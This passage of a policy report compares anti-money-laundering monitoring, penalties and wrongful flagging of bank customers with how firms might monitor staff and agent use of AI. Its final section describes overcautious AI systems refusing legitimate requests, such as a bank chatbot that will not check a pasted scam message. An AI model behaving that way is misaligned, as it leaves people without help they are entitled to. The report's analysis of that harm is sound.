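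This proposal copies the more manageable part of AML. Few customers need enough computing power to train a leading model, and a provider can measure how much each one uses. The report would resemble a CTR, which depends on an amount and requires no judgment about intentions. A customer could avoid it by splitting the work between several providers, as a launderer avoids a CTR by splitting cash between banks. The report would do almost nothing about misuse inside a bank, where a thief needs only an ordinary account.

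A law could require AI developers to file suspicious activity reports on any user they suspect of a crime. This would have brought the Tumbler Ridge account to police attention, but it would also recreate the conditions in Takáts's model. Developers would be unsure about nearly every user, and if they were fined only for missed cases, they would have reason to report anyone who wrote something alarming, including novelists and fraud investigators.

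The number of reports would depend heavily on the legal test. If developers with a billion users reported one user in 10,000 each year, they would file 100,000 reports, about a ninth of Britain's SAR total. If they filed as many reports per user as US firms file SARs per resident, the total would be 14 million. A duty limited to a few serious crimes, with a test stricter than "reason to suspect", is therefore much easier to defend than a copy of the SAR rule.

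**Sharing flags between firms.** A user banned by one AI provider can open an account with another within minutes, so a warning from the first could help the second. Members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Since 2001, US law has protected banks that share suspicions with each other. In fiscal 2025 more than 7,200 institutions were registered to do so, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, 1.4% of the total, mentioned shared information. Legal permission alone may therefore produce little sharing among AI firms.

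AI firms could start by sharing technical evidence, such as the text of an attack or the address of a criminal server. This helps others block the method and is less likely to harm an innocent person than sharing a list of names.

### What a receiving body would need

A body that received reports on AI misuse would first need them to identify someone. A bank has checked its customer's identity, but an AI provider may know only an email address and a payment card. When the user works for a bank, only the bank may be able to identify the employee, and only the provider may have a copy of the prompts. Their reports would therefore need a common reference number to link them.

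The reports would also need fixed fields for the kind of misuse, the tool, the date and the accounts involved, as well as a written explanation. FinCEN's phrase for deepfake fraud is a simple version of such a field. If the reports contained only free text, an investigator who searched for "invoice fraud" would miss a report that described it in other words.

Urgent reports need a separate route. FinCEN's program to help victims recover money stolen through online fraud handled only 392 referrals in fiscal 2025. Of the $363 million reported to it, partners froze half, and victims got back $95.5 million. These cases start with a known loss and a payment to trace, so they are much easier to act on than a typical SAR. A report of a planned attack or a theft in progress would justify the same urgent handling, while a report on an employee who misused a chatbot last month could wait.

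If someone spent half an hour on each report, 100,000 reports would require about 33 people, and the volume of US SARs would require 1,600. A government that could pay for only 33 would have to set a legal test that limited reports to about 100,000, or accept that most would sit unread in a database.

From its first day, the body should also record outcomes, which US agencies are still struggling to do after decades of SARs. Investigators could mark each report they open as useful, already known, too vague or mistaken. Once a year, the body could send each firm the totals for every type of report it files. These would reveal little about any one investigation, but a firm could learn, for example, that nine out of ten of its reports on suspected data theft had been too vague to use.

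## Penalties and the rules that firms must meet

Regulators are no better than banks at counting the launderers a bank missed. They can check whether the bank had a monitoring program, paid for enough staff, filed its reports on time and fixed problems as promised, and most AML penalties are for such failures. The rules that now apply to AI use in banks, brokers, insurers and hospitals follow the same pattern. No regulator appears to have fined any of these firms yet for failing to monitor how staff or AI agents use AI.

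### What AML penalties punish

In October 2026 the OCC fined Bank of America, the second-largest US bank, $750 million, the largest penalty in the OCC's history. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the bank's software had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions, and the bank filed many SARs late. The bank had known for years that potentially suspicious activity was not reaching its investigators. Its AML staff lacked skills and training, and its auditors had overlooked long-standing problems that examiners later found.

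In December 2024 the bank had also agreed to an OCC order requiring it to repair its program. More than a year later, it had completed few of the significant steps.

FinCEN imposed its own penalty of $1.2 billion for failures that included late reports on more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions. Over $1 billion of this involved priority threats such as Chinese laundering networks, according to *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026). The bank should have reported these sums as suspicious, and FinCEN did not have to prove how much of the money was criminal. The $1.96 billion in that headline counts $750 million twice, because FinCEN credited that much of its penalty to the OCC's, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*. Including a small sanctions settlement, the bank therefore owes about $1.21 billion, the total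 the U.S. Treasury gives.

Regulators can penalize a bank as heavily for breaking an agreement or withholding information as for the original fault. Starling Bank, a British online bank, agreed with its regulator in 2021 to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers until its controls improved. It then opened more than 54,000 accounts for such customers, and the regulator fined it £29 million in 2024. In July 2026 Sweden's Swedbank agreed to pay NYDFS $50 million for withholding information about its dealings with the law firm at the center of the Panama Papers leak. Morrison Foerster notes that this penalty was for the bank's lack of candor, not the underlying AML conduct.

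### Penalties over time

The best official total dates from 2016, when GAO reported about $5.2 billion in fines, penalties and forfeitures for Bank Secrecy Act violations from 2009 to 2015, or roughly $740 million a year. FinCEN's three largest penalties alone, all since late 2023, add up to $5.9 billion.

| Year | Firm | FinCEN's penalty | A main failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Wachovia | $110 million | Poor monitoring of Mexican currency exchanges; capped alerts |
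| 2012 | HSBC | $500 million | Left out wires from countries it rated as lower-risk, including Mexico |
| 2014 | JPMorgan Chase | $461 million | Did not report its suspicions about Bernard Madoff in the United States |
| 2018 | U.S. Bank | $185 million | Capped alerts |
| 2021 | Capital One | $390 million | Missed reports on check-cashing businesses |
| 2023 | Binance | $3.4 billion | Filed no SARs |
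| 2024 | TD Bank | $1.3 billion | Left most transactions unmonitored |
| 2026 | Bank of America | $1.2 billion | Late reports; activity not passed to investigators |

Most of these penalties overlap with other authorities' penalties, so adding up press releases gives too high a total. A few huge cases also dominate the total, and one settlement can double a year's figure. The increase therefore doesn't show that banks' monitoring got worse, since it may reflect bigger firms, a new kind of firm in Binance's case, or regulators who were readier to punish.

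Enforcement orders describe only the firms that regulators caught. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, FinCEN fines a handful of firms in a typical year, and examiners keep most of their criticisms confidential. The orders are good evidence of how monitoring can fail but poor evidence of how often it does. They probably also overrepresent failures that are easy to document. A regulator can easily quote an email refusing to hire investigators, but nobody may ever notice that an analyst misjudged 300 alerts in good faith.

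### What "willful" means

FinCEN's orders usually call the violations "willful". To establish this in a civil case, FinCEN has to show only that a firm recklessly disregarded its duties or was willfully blind, meaning that it avoided learning facts it had reason to suspect. FinCEN does not have to show that anyone had a bad motive or knew the conduct was illegal, though criminal prosecutors generally have to prove that the defendant knew it was.

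The maximum penalty is much higher for willful violations than for negligent ones. Before adjustments for inflation, the Act allows $500 for a negligent violation, plus up to $50,000 for a pattern of negligence. For a willful violation it allows $25,000, or up to $100,000 if the transaction was that large. When a firm lacks an adequate program, each day and each office can count as a separate violation. Ten years without an adequate program would allow a penalty of about $91 million for one office, or $912 million for ten. The legal maximum for a large bank is therefore so high that the actual penalty depends mostly on FinCEN's judgment and on negotiation.

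Whether a firm was reckless usually depends on whether it had been warned. A coding error that nobody could reasonably have noticed is not reckless. But U.S. Bank had test results showing that its alert caps hid suspicious activity, and it stopped the tests. The orders quote so many internal memos about budgets and staffing because those memos are evidence of warnings. Unfortunately, this gives managers a reason to discourage staff from writing them.

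Individuals can be liable too, though such cases are rare. Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, agreed in 2017 to pay $250,000 and to stay out of similar jobs for three years.

The civil standard in the Bank Secrecy Act does not cover AI misuse in general, and other laws have their own tests. But a log of prompts could serve as evidence in the same way as the memos, since a firm that keeps a log without reading it still has a dated record of what it could have noticed.

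### Do fines change conduct?

In March 2010 Wachovia agreed to pay $160 million. From 2004 to 2007 it had handled at least $373 billion in wires for Mexican currency exchanges without monitoring them properly, and it had capped the number of alerts to fit the size of its staff. The case is a partial exception to the rule that regulators penalize banks for failures in their anti-money-laundering programs and not for the laundering itself, because $110 million of the total was a forfeiture that matched the drug money investigators had traced, about 0.03% of the value of the wires.

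U.S. Bank was capping its own alerts when Wachovia was penalized. Its managers knew about the penalty but kept the caps for another four years. TD Bank's senior staff knew about U.S. Bank's penalty and still left nearly all of their thresholds untested.

Money explains part of this. Wells Fargo, which had bought Wachovia, earned $12.3 billion in 2009, so the penalty equaled about five days' profit. A hypothetical bank that saves $50 million a year on AML staff for eight years saves $400 million. If it has a one in four chance of a $600 million fine, it loses only $150 million on average. To remove the gain, regulators would have to raise the chance of a fine to two in three or the fine itself to $1.6 billion. This example leaves out legal fees, look-backs and limits on growth, which can cost more than the fine. It also assumes that a single owner makes the decision, while in practice a manager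 can collect bonuses for low costs and leave years before the bank pays.

Statistical studies of banks after enforcement give mixed answers, and few deal with AML:

- Köster and Pelster (2017), in *Financial penalties and bank performance*, studied 671 penalties of all kinds on 68 listed banks from 2007 to 2014. Penalties reduced pre-tax profit, but the shares of penalised banks tended to do better. Investors may have been relieved that the cases were over, or the banks may have gained more from the misconduct than they paid.
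- Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2017), in *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, looked at orders against US banks from 2000 to 2010. After serious orders about financial soundness, banks reduced their risky assets and bad loans but did not raise their capital.

The Italian study, which found that banks filed more reports after AML inspections, is more relevant. None of these studies measures whether a fine led a bank to catch more laundering.

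Enforcement can change the bank that receives it. TD Bank expected to spend about $500 million repairing its US controls in fiscal 2025 alone. But UBS needed a second and much larger penalty, and Bank of America made little progress under its 2024 order. The evidence that a fine on one bank changes the others is weaker still, and the sequence of penalties from Wachovia to U.S. Bank to TD Bank suggests that it doesn't. A firm that has never been penalized for its AI monitoring is unlikely to build a good system merely because another firm has been penalized.

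### The complaint about paperwork

Banks have long complained that examiners care more about documents than about catching criminals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agreed in October 2025, criticising a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" in a speech that FinCEN quotes in its April 2026 proposal.

An examiner who reviews 50 closed alerts can tell within a day that five have no written explanation. Finding out whether the bank missed a laundering network could take months, and might be impossible. The examiner might therefore criticise the five files, and the bank might respond by having its analysts write longer notes on every alert, which takes time they could have spent on suspicious customers.

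The people making this complaint mostly want lighter supervision, and outsiders can't check their claim because examination reports are confidential. The published orders don't support the strong form of the complaint. Regulators punished TD Bank for never monitoring billions of transactions, not for missing notes. But the published orders cover the worst cases, and a bank with a reasonable program could still spend much of its budget responding to examiners' minor criticisms.

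It is also unclear what results a regulator should ask for instead, because detection rates are unknown. Until agencies record which reports they used, rewarding banks for useful reports will involve guesswork.

### The US proposals of 2026

In its April proposal, FinCEN responds by separating a program's design from its operation. A firm would have an effective program if it *established* and *maintained* one. Establishing it would require the same four pillars as now, a documented assessment of the firm's own risks, and a compliance officer based in the United States. Maintaining it would mean carrying it out "in all material respects".

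A bank could still be penalized for a flawed program design. If the design was sound, FinCEN and the bank's supervisor would generally act under the program rule only against "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out. Suppose two banks each let 40 alerts wait too long. The first had assigned enough staff but fell behind for a week during a software update. The second had known for a year that it had half the staff it needed. FinCEN would probably treat the first delay as isolated and the second as a sign of a systemic failure.

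FinCEN's examples of material failures resemble past cases. One is a bank that doesn't carry out its procedures consistently because it lacks resources, as happened at U.S. Bank. Another is a monitoring system that fails to capture material volumes or types of transactions, as at TD Bank. The proposal would therefore probably not have spared either bank. A bank could learn of such failures from tests, examiners' informal comments, its own staff or reports on backlogs, and would risk action if it did not reasonably address them.

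A bank that enters a new country or offers a new product would also have to reassess its risks and, where necessary, change its controls. If it did not, FinCEN could treat the program as no longer properly established, and the bank would lose the protection.

Several other parts would change how supervision works:

- Banks would direct more attention to high-risk customers and less to low-risk ones. Examiners would check that these choices follow from a reasonable assessment but would not substitute their own judgment.
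- Banking supervisors acting under FinCEN's authority would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before any significant AML action and consider its views.
- Firms would have to review the government's list of priority threats and take account of those that apply to them. They would not have to incorporate the list until the final rule takes effect, as FinCEN's *Program NPRM FactSheet* (2026) explains.

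The higher threshold for penalties would apply only to banks, not to brokers such as UBS Financial Services and Canaccord, though FinCEN asked whether to extend it. The proposal would leave criminal liability unchanged.

FinCEN also encourages firms to try machine learning and generative AI in their AML work. It promises that responsible experiments will not raise the risk of a penalty "solely" because a firm used new technology. When deciding whether to act against a bank, its director would count effective use of AI in the bank's favor if it produced "demonstrable outputs". This should reassure a bank that wants to test a language model as a first reviewer, but it would not protect a bank whose model closed thousands of real alerts unchecked. These passages cover AI as a tool for monitoring payments and do not create a duty to monitor how staff use AI.

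In July, the Federal Reserve proposed rules matching those the other banking agencies had proposed in April. PYMNTS's *Fed Joins Banking Regulators to Overhaul Financial Crime-Fighting Rules* (2026) described the rules as an overhaul. The Fed's proposal also distinguishes "significant or systemic" failures from "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones.

#### Objections to the proposals

The phrase "significant or systemic" sets no numerical threshold. If a bank lost 5% of a month's foreign-currency wires, as UBS did, its lawyers could call the gap isolated even if its regulator called it systemic. Small gaps are also the cheapest to fix, and examiners who have to wait until a gap is significant may intervene too late. Examiners could still comment informally, and a bank would be taking a risk by ignoring them, but UBS and Bank of America were slow to act even under formal orders.

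A second worry is that the proposal could reward a different sort of paperwork, the well-written risk assessment. TD Bank had no document to support its claim that domestic ACH payments were low-risk. A bank with equally bad judgment but a well-written assessment would be harder to challenge. FinCEN anticipates this and says that it does not want "paper programs". Its example is a bank that keeps treating an activity as low-risk after its own tests show otherwise, but this safeguard works only if somebody runs the tests.

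Banks worry that examiners will keep second-guessing them regardless of the new rule. In comments on FinCEN's 2024 proposal, they asked for assurance that they could move staff away from low-risk customers without criticism and that an "effective" program need not be perfect. FinCEN has withdrawn that proposal and accepts both points in its 2026 version. On balance, the new version is a sensible correction for routine examinations, but it makes regulators rely more on banks to be honest about their own risks.

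#### What is final

All of the AML program rules were still proposals in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. If FinCEN adopts its version unchanged, the rule will take effect 12 months after it is issued, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. The accounting firm BDO expects a separate AML rule to take effect by January 18, 2027. That rule covers companies that issue payment stablecoins, a kind of digital money.

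The OCC and FDIC have already finalized a broader change to supervision. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reported in August that the agencies had directed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and had limited supervisory look-backs. If this leads to fewer AML look-backs, the public will learn less about what banks missed. U.S. Bank, for example, filed more than 2,000 late SARs because of its look-back.

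### What firms must do about AI use now

US law has no single rule requiring banks, brokers, insurers or hospitals to monitor AI use. Older duties about records, supervision and data security cover parts of it, and how much they cover varies by sector.

**Banks.** From 2011 to April 2026, the main guidance on automated decisions was a Federal Reserve and OCC document on model risk, the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. It asked banks to list their models, have people who did not build a model check it, and compare its output with actual outcomes. The banking agencies then replaced it with more flexible guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. The new guidance therefore covers a model that scores customers for laundering but not the AI assistant that an analyst uses to write up the case. Also in April 2026, FinCEN argued that model-risk guidance could be "overly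 burdensome and ill-fitted" for AML models.

Data-security rules come closer to requiring firms to monitor AI use. New York requires the financial firms it licenses, including insurers, to monitor what authorised users do with confidential data. In October 2024 the state's financial regulator, NYDFS, advised these firms to consider watching for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract such data, and blocking queries that would expose it to a public AI tool. The advice created no new duties, but a firm that ignored it and then suffered a leak would be expected to explain why. A federal rule for lenders and other financial firms outside banking similarly requires them to monitor and log the activity of authorised users.

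FINRA applies its ordinary supervision rules to brokers' use of generative AI. A broker must have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, must review certain communications, and must generally keep business communications for at least three years. If a chatbot writes to a client, the firm has to treat the message much like one from an employee. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep an employee's prompt asking for a summary of a research report. FINRA encourages firms to log prompts and outputs but has not made this a separate rule. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal that would have governed how brokers and advisers use predictive technology with investors.

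**Insurers.** The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state regulators, published a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have adopted it. The bulletin calls for insurers to have a written program covering governance, testing, outside vendors and human oversight, which regulators can ask to see. It is mainly about unfair or inaccurate decisions, such as a model wrongly denying claims. An insurer could comply fully without knowing that a claims handler was pasting medical files into a personal chatbot account.

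**Hospitals.** The strictest US duty comes from HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Its security rule requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine" activity in systems holding electronic patient data, and to review activity records regularly. This duty covers approved AI tools that handle patient records, and the hospital also needs a privacy contract with the vendor. HIPAA does not specify how many log entries someone must read or which patterns to look for.

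Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to devote enough resources to monitoring user activity, technical anomalies and cyberattacks. The Act was not written for AI, but its requirement to monitor anomalies would reasonably cover an AI agent that downloads the client list at 3 a.m.

The AI Act's duties for deployers are more specific. A firm that uses a high-risk AI system will have to:

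- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months;
- suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it finds a serious risk.

The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties and the reporting duty to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and life insurance pricing, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Banks will be able to meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

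Using a general assistant to draft emails is not normally high-risk under the AI Act, so these duties will not require a firm to read its employees' prompts. But software that evaluates employees' behavior can count as high-risk, so the Act may regulate an AI system that a bank buys to monitor its staff more strictly than the assistant the staff use.

### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no published penalty against a bank, broker, insurer or hospital specifically for failing to monitor AI use. The nearest cases concern related failures:

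| Case | Penalty or settlement | Failure | Why it is not an AI-use monitoring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorial Healthcare System, Florida, 2017 | $5.5 million | Did not regularly review records of who opened patient files | No AI |
| Delphia and Global Predictions, 2024 | $400,000 together | Made false claims about their use of AI | Concerned advertising |
| Two Sigma, 2025 | $90 million | Left known weaknesses in its investment models, which an employee had altered without approval | Concerned trading models |
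| Earnest Operations, Massachusetts, 2025 | $2.5 million | Did not test a lending model adequately for unfair results | Concerned decisions about borrowers |

The hospital case is the best guide to what an AI case might look like. Somebody used a former employee's login at an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records daily for a year, affecting about 80,000 people. The hospital system had policies and logs, and had identified the risk in its own assessments for several years, but nobody reviewed the logs properly. The same rule would apply if the access had come through a forgotten AI agent instead of a former employee's login.

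Two Sigma's case suggests how regulators might treat a firm that gives an AI agent too much access. The firm knew that employees could change important settings in its models but took years to fix this. The SEC punished the firm for the delay without needing a law about AI. Regulators could also punish firms solely for failing to keep AI records, as they did when banks failed to keep bankers' private messages.

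The absence of AI penalties is weak evidence that firms monitor well or that regulators don't care. Enforcement of the 1970 Bank Secrecy Act also started slowly. Its first widely publicised case came in 1985, when Bank of Boston paid $500,000 for not reporting $1.2 billion in cash transfers with foreign banks. AI cases may come sooner, because regulators can use the rules they already have.

### Evidence of detection or evidence of a process?

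Nearly all of these rules ask for evidence of a process. Some come closer than others to asking whether the process works:

| Rule | What a firm must show | Nearest thing to a test of results |
|---|---|---|
| US AML program rules | Controls, an officer, training | Independent testing |
| FinCEN's proposal | The same, plus risk assessments and proof that the program operates | Credit for useful reports and "demonstrable outputs" |
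| FINRA's supervision rules | Written procedures and reviews | Yearly testing of the procedures |
| US insurance bulletin | A written AI program | Tests for errors and unfair discrimination |
| HIPAA security rule | Logs and regular reviews | Periodic evaluation of safeguards |
| EU AI Act, for deployers | Logs and trained overseers | Monitoring of how the system performs |

None of these rules requires a firm to know what share of misuse it catches. This is reasonable for laundering, since a bank can't know. Process rules are also useful. TD Bank and Canaccord broke even the basic ones, and a regulator who had insisted on a list of unmonitored payment types or unread reports could have stopped much of the damage.

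Regulators could ask for more when the monitoring covers AI use. A firm can plant test prompts, sample traffic that raised no alert, and compare its log with the provider's bill. An examiner could ask for the results, just as they would ask for a training record. If a hospital plants 200 prompts containing invented patient data and catches 150, its regulator learns more from that result than from a 40-page policy.

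However, a firm can use easy tests, or it can stop testing when the results are bad, as U.S. Bank did. Fining firms for low scores would encourage both. It would be better to require the tests, let the regulator choose some of the test prompts, and penalize only firms that hide poor results or fail to correct them. A hospital that caught 150 of the 200 prompts and fixed the filter would then be less likely to be penalized than one that never ran the test.

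## Customers and staff who are wrongly flagged

A bank that misses a launderer risks a fine, while any harm from a false alert falls mostly on the customer. Usually an analyst closes the alert and the customer never hears of it. But some false alerts lead to a frozen payment or a closed account, often with no reason given. AI-use monitoring can harm people in similar ways, though the person flagged is often an employee. The law bars banks from telling customers about suspicious activity reports (SARs), but no similar law stops a firm from explaining why it flagged someone's AI use.

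### From an alert to a closed account

Suppose the furniture importer's $48,000 was for a genuine order that the bank's file does not mention. The bank may ask for an invoice, and ask again when the next shipment triggers the same scenario. A bank that monitors in real time may hold the outgoing payment while it waits for an answer. The bank may close the account if it files several SARs on the importer. According to the Cato Institute's *Understanding Debanking*, each SAR counts against a customer, because regulators can fine a bank heavily if the customer later proves to be a criminal.

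The National Consumer Law Center's *Statement for the Record* (2025) retells the case of a Brooklyn man who did not learn that Chase had closed his account until his cards stopped working. A representative told him that the bank's security team had made the decision, but would not transfer his call. Because nobody told him what the bank suspected, he could not disprove it. This is an anecdote, but American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* reports that many complaints follow the same pattern, and that customers often wait 30 to 60 days for their money.

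The larger documented cases involve fraud filters, which often freeze money immediately. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts were improperly frozen or closed from 2011 to 2016. The bank had relied largely on an automated system. Bank of America froze about 350,000 unemployment benefit cards in California during the pandemic. Criminals probably held many of the cards, but the bank was slow to help the people who really were unemployed. A judge later barred it from freezing these accounts based on an automated filter alone, and federal regulators fined it $225 million.

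The National Consumer Law Center also repeats a claim that 90 to 95% of the people banks report are probably innocent. The claim is based on the Bank Policy Institute's survey, in which banks heard back from law enforcement about a median of 4% of their SARs. But the lack of a response doesn't show that a customer was innocent, and the true share is unknown.

Customers whose accounts are closed can find it hard to open another. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) notes that 80% of banks consult reporting agencies when someone applies for an account, and that the two largest, ChexSystems and Early Warning Services, keep lists of people whose accounts a bank has closed. It also cites a 2014 study in which banks had closed 6% of accounts against the customer's wishes in the previous year. Most of those closures followed unpaid negative balances, so the 6% is a poor measure of closures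 caused by false alerts.

### What a bank may tell the customer

US law forbids banks from disclosing a SAR or anything that would reveal that one exists. The secrecy keeps suspects from moving their money or destroying evidence, and protects the staff who file. It also protects innocent customers to some extent, since a SAR records only a suspicion and could ruin someone's reputation if it leaked.

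Secrecy also has to cover customers who have no SAR. If a bank told them that it had filed nothing, other customers could infer from its refusal to answer that it had filed a SAR on them. Federal rules exempt FinCEN's database from the usual rights to see and correct government records. A customer therefore can't find out whether a SAR exists or challenge a mistake in it.

Many banks took the secrecy further than the law does and refused to discuss the account at all. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued on September 2, addresses this. The law protects the report, but not the facts and transactions behind it. A bank may therefore:

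- ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money;
- discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions that concern it;
- tell a customer that a delay, restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity;
- warn a customer who may be a victim of fraud, or who may be moving money for criminals without knowing it.

An attentive customer might guess from such a conversation that the bank had filed a SAR. Even so, the agencies do not count sharing the underlying facts alone as revealing the filing.

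The statement creates no new duty. Morrison Foerster reads it as a signal that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming, but a cautious bank can still say nothing, which carries no risk of breaking the secrecy rule. *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* (Pratt, 2026) argues for making reasons compulsory. In Britain, for contracts made since April 28, 2026, banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account, with exceptions for suspected crime. Those exceptions probably cover many of the customers whom AML monitoring flags.

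### Why banks drop whole groups of customers

De-risking can be reasonable even when a bank believes nearly all the customers are honest. Suppose a money-transfer firm's account earns a bank $30,000 a year. Its payments raise 200 alerts a year, each costing $100 to review. The bank also estimates a one in 1,000 chance each year that the firm is hiding something that would bring a $20 million penalty. The reviews cost $20,000 and the expected penalty is another $20,000, so the bank expects to lose $10,000 a year on a customer it considers 99.9% safe. These numbers are invented, but in a 2023 strategy paper, the US Treasury also identified profitability as the main reason for de-risking.

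The effects are hard to measure, since banks seldom say why they left. The better studies mostly predate the current dispute:

- **Charities.** In 2017 the Charity & Security Network published a survey of a random sample of 305 US nonprofits that work abroad. Two thirds had had trouble with banks. About 37% reported delayed transfers, but only about 6% reported closed accounts. The random sample makes this better evidence than a count of complaints, though the charities could not know whether AML rules were the cause.
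- **Money-transfer firms.** In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of the firms that replied could no longer get banking services. Only 82 firms took part, and those in trouble had more reason to answer.
- **The Mexican border.** GAO surveyed banks there and estimated in 2018 that 80% had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, with a margin of error of 11 points. This counts banks that closed at least one such account, so it does not measure how many customers were affected or innocent.
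- **Small and poor countries.** Economists at the Bank for International Settlements used payment-network data to count correspondent banks, which make international payments for other banks. The number fell by about 20% from 2011 to 2018, and fell more in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. Mergers and low profits explain some of the decline.

The Cato Institute cites reports that Muslims in the United States are more than twice as likely as the general public to have trouble with financial institutions. It suggests that geography is a likelier explanation than faith, because the problems often involved foreign transfers and flagged keywords. Either way, a customer who cannot send money to a parent is harmed, and a rule about countries can burden one religious group heavily even if it doesn't mention religion.

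De-risking can also make laundering harder to detect. If migrants lose a licensed transfer service and give their cash to a courier instead, no bank sees the payment.

### The dispute over account closures in the United States

In August 2025 President Trump ordered banking regulators to look for "debanking", which means refusing or closing accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. The Small Business Administration told its roughly 5,000 lenders to review past account closures and loan denials, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Opens ‘Debanking’ Probe Even as Employees Remain Sidelined*. In 2026 the OCC, FDIC and NCUA issued final rules that forbid their examiners from pushing banks to drop customers for these reasons.

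The OCC published its main findings on October 14, 2026, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) describes bank policies that restricted coal, firearms, tobacco and digital-asset businesses, among others. Brown (2026) lists individual cases in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*. PNC refused credit to a media company after employees objected to its owners' conservative views. Capital One turned away groups supporting abortion rights as well as a gun rights organization. JPMorgan Chase employees altered records to remove references to a retailer's politics.

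When the OCC released preliminary findings in December 2025, the Georgetown law professor Adam Levitin called them a "nothing burger" that showed extra scrutiny but no denial of service, Banking Dive reported. The final report does document denials, which partly answers his criticism, but the OCC acknowledged that it could not quantify them. It also accepted that AML duties can justify refusing a customer, but warned that banks could use them as a "pretext". The CFPB then began its own action against the banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026).

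Banks deny that they discriminate and partly blame their regulators. JPMorgan Chase said its policies prohibit political and religious discrimination, that it had improved its practices, and that years of regulatory scrutiny had made the industry too cautious. The Cato Institute also blames the government for most debanking, but it bases this view on sorting publicized examples rather than counting closures. It wants Congress to repeal SAR secrecy.

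Americans for Financial Reform, a progressive coalition, called debanking "an excuse for political attacks" and considers poor people's access to banking more important. The National Consumer Law Center wants fast ways to dispute a freeze, but also strict AML enforcement, because its clients are often victims of fraud. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) told a Senate hearing that her staff had found 11,955 complaints about closed or refused accounts in three years. Customers commonly complained that they got no warning, no explanation and no chance to appeal.

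Only 35 of 8,361 detailed complaints about account closures since 2012 contained any of the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian", according to a Reuters count published in Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025). This search will miss some cases, such as a complaint that mentions only a mosque or a gun shop. A lawyer at the Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal group, also pointed out that customers can't complain about a reason they never learn.

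Banks also can't reveal everything their supervisors tell them. In *Statement of Julie Andersen Hill* (2025), a law professor told the Senate that regulators treat these communications as their own confidential property, so neither customers nor banks can easily prove why an account was closed. Some banks did refuse customers for political reasons, but these cases were probably a small share of all closures. No one knows what share resulted from mistaken AML suspicion, and counting more complaints won't reveal it.

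### Employees flagged for their prompts

There appear to be no published figures on how many employees firms have wrongly disciplined or watched because of flagged prompts. The known cases mostly involve employees who did break a rule. In February 2026, for example, KPMG Australia confirmed that it had fined a partner A$10,000 for uploading training material to an AI tool to answer a test about using AI. The firm had caught more than two dozen staff cheating with AI in that financial year. Such reports don't include people a firm suspected and then cleared.

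Many people could be wrongly flagged. In the earlier example, a filter for deliberate misuse raised about 2,000 false alerts a day. If the firm has 50,000 employees and 250 working days a year, that is about 500,000 false alerts a year, or an average of ten per employee. A manager might see a pattern in ten alerts beside someone's name. But ten is only the average for innocent staff, and a fraud investigator could have hundreds.

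Prompts can also be more private than payments to suppliers. An employee may ask an AI assistant how to tell a manager about an illness, or how to complain about a manager. A reviewer looking for leaked client data will read these prompts too.

In Europe, an employer needs a legitimate reason to monitor staff, must tell them about it, and must not collect more than the purpose requires. In the leading case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the national courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. In December 2024 France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring, which included software that took regular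 screenshots of employees' computers. A firm that keeps every AI prompt and lets any manager search them could face the same objections, although neither case involved prompts.

The EU's data protection law also generally forbids decisions based only on automated processing if they seriously affect a person. A bank could use a filter to select a prompt for review, but it could not normally dismiss the employee who wrote it unless a person had considered the evidence. Having a manager approve whatever the software recommends would not meet this requirement.

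**In the United States**, employers have much more freedom. Federal law generally lets them monitor their own systems for business reasons or with consent, which many obtain through a staff policy. New York requires employers to give new hires written notice of monitoring. Labor law protects employees who act together over pay and conditions, so punishing someone for asking an AI tool to draft a joint complaint could be illegal. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a person to review AI-driven dismissals and discipline. The state's privacy regulator has adopted narrower rules. From January 2027, firms that let software make such decisions must give notice and explain the decisions on request.

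### Legitimate work that AI systems block

An overcautious AI system can harm people by refusing legitimate requests, even if it never accuses them of anything. For example, a bank's chatbot may refuse to help a customer who pastes in a scam message and asks whether it is genuine, because the text looks like fraud. No bank or insurer appears to publish how often this happens, and *BioFirewall* reports refusal rates for biologists, not bank customers.

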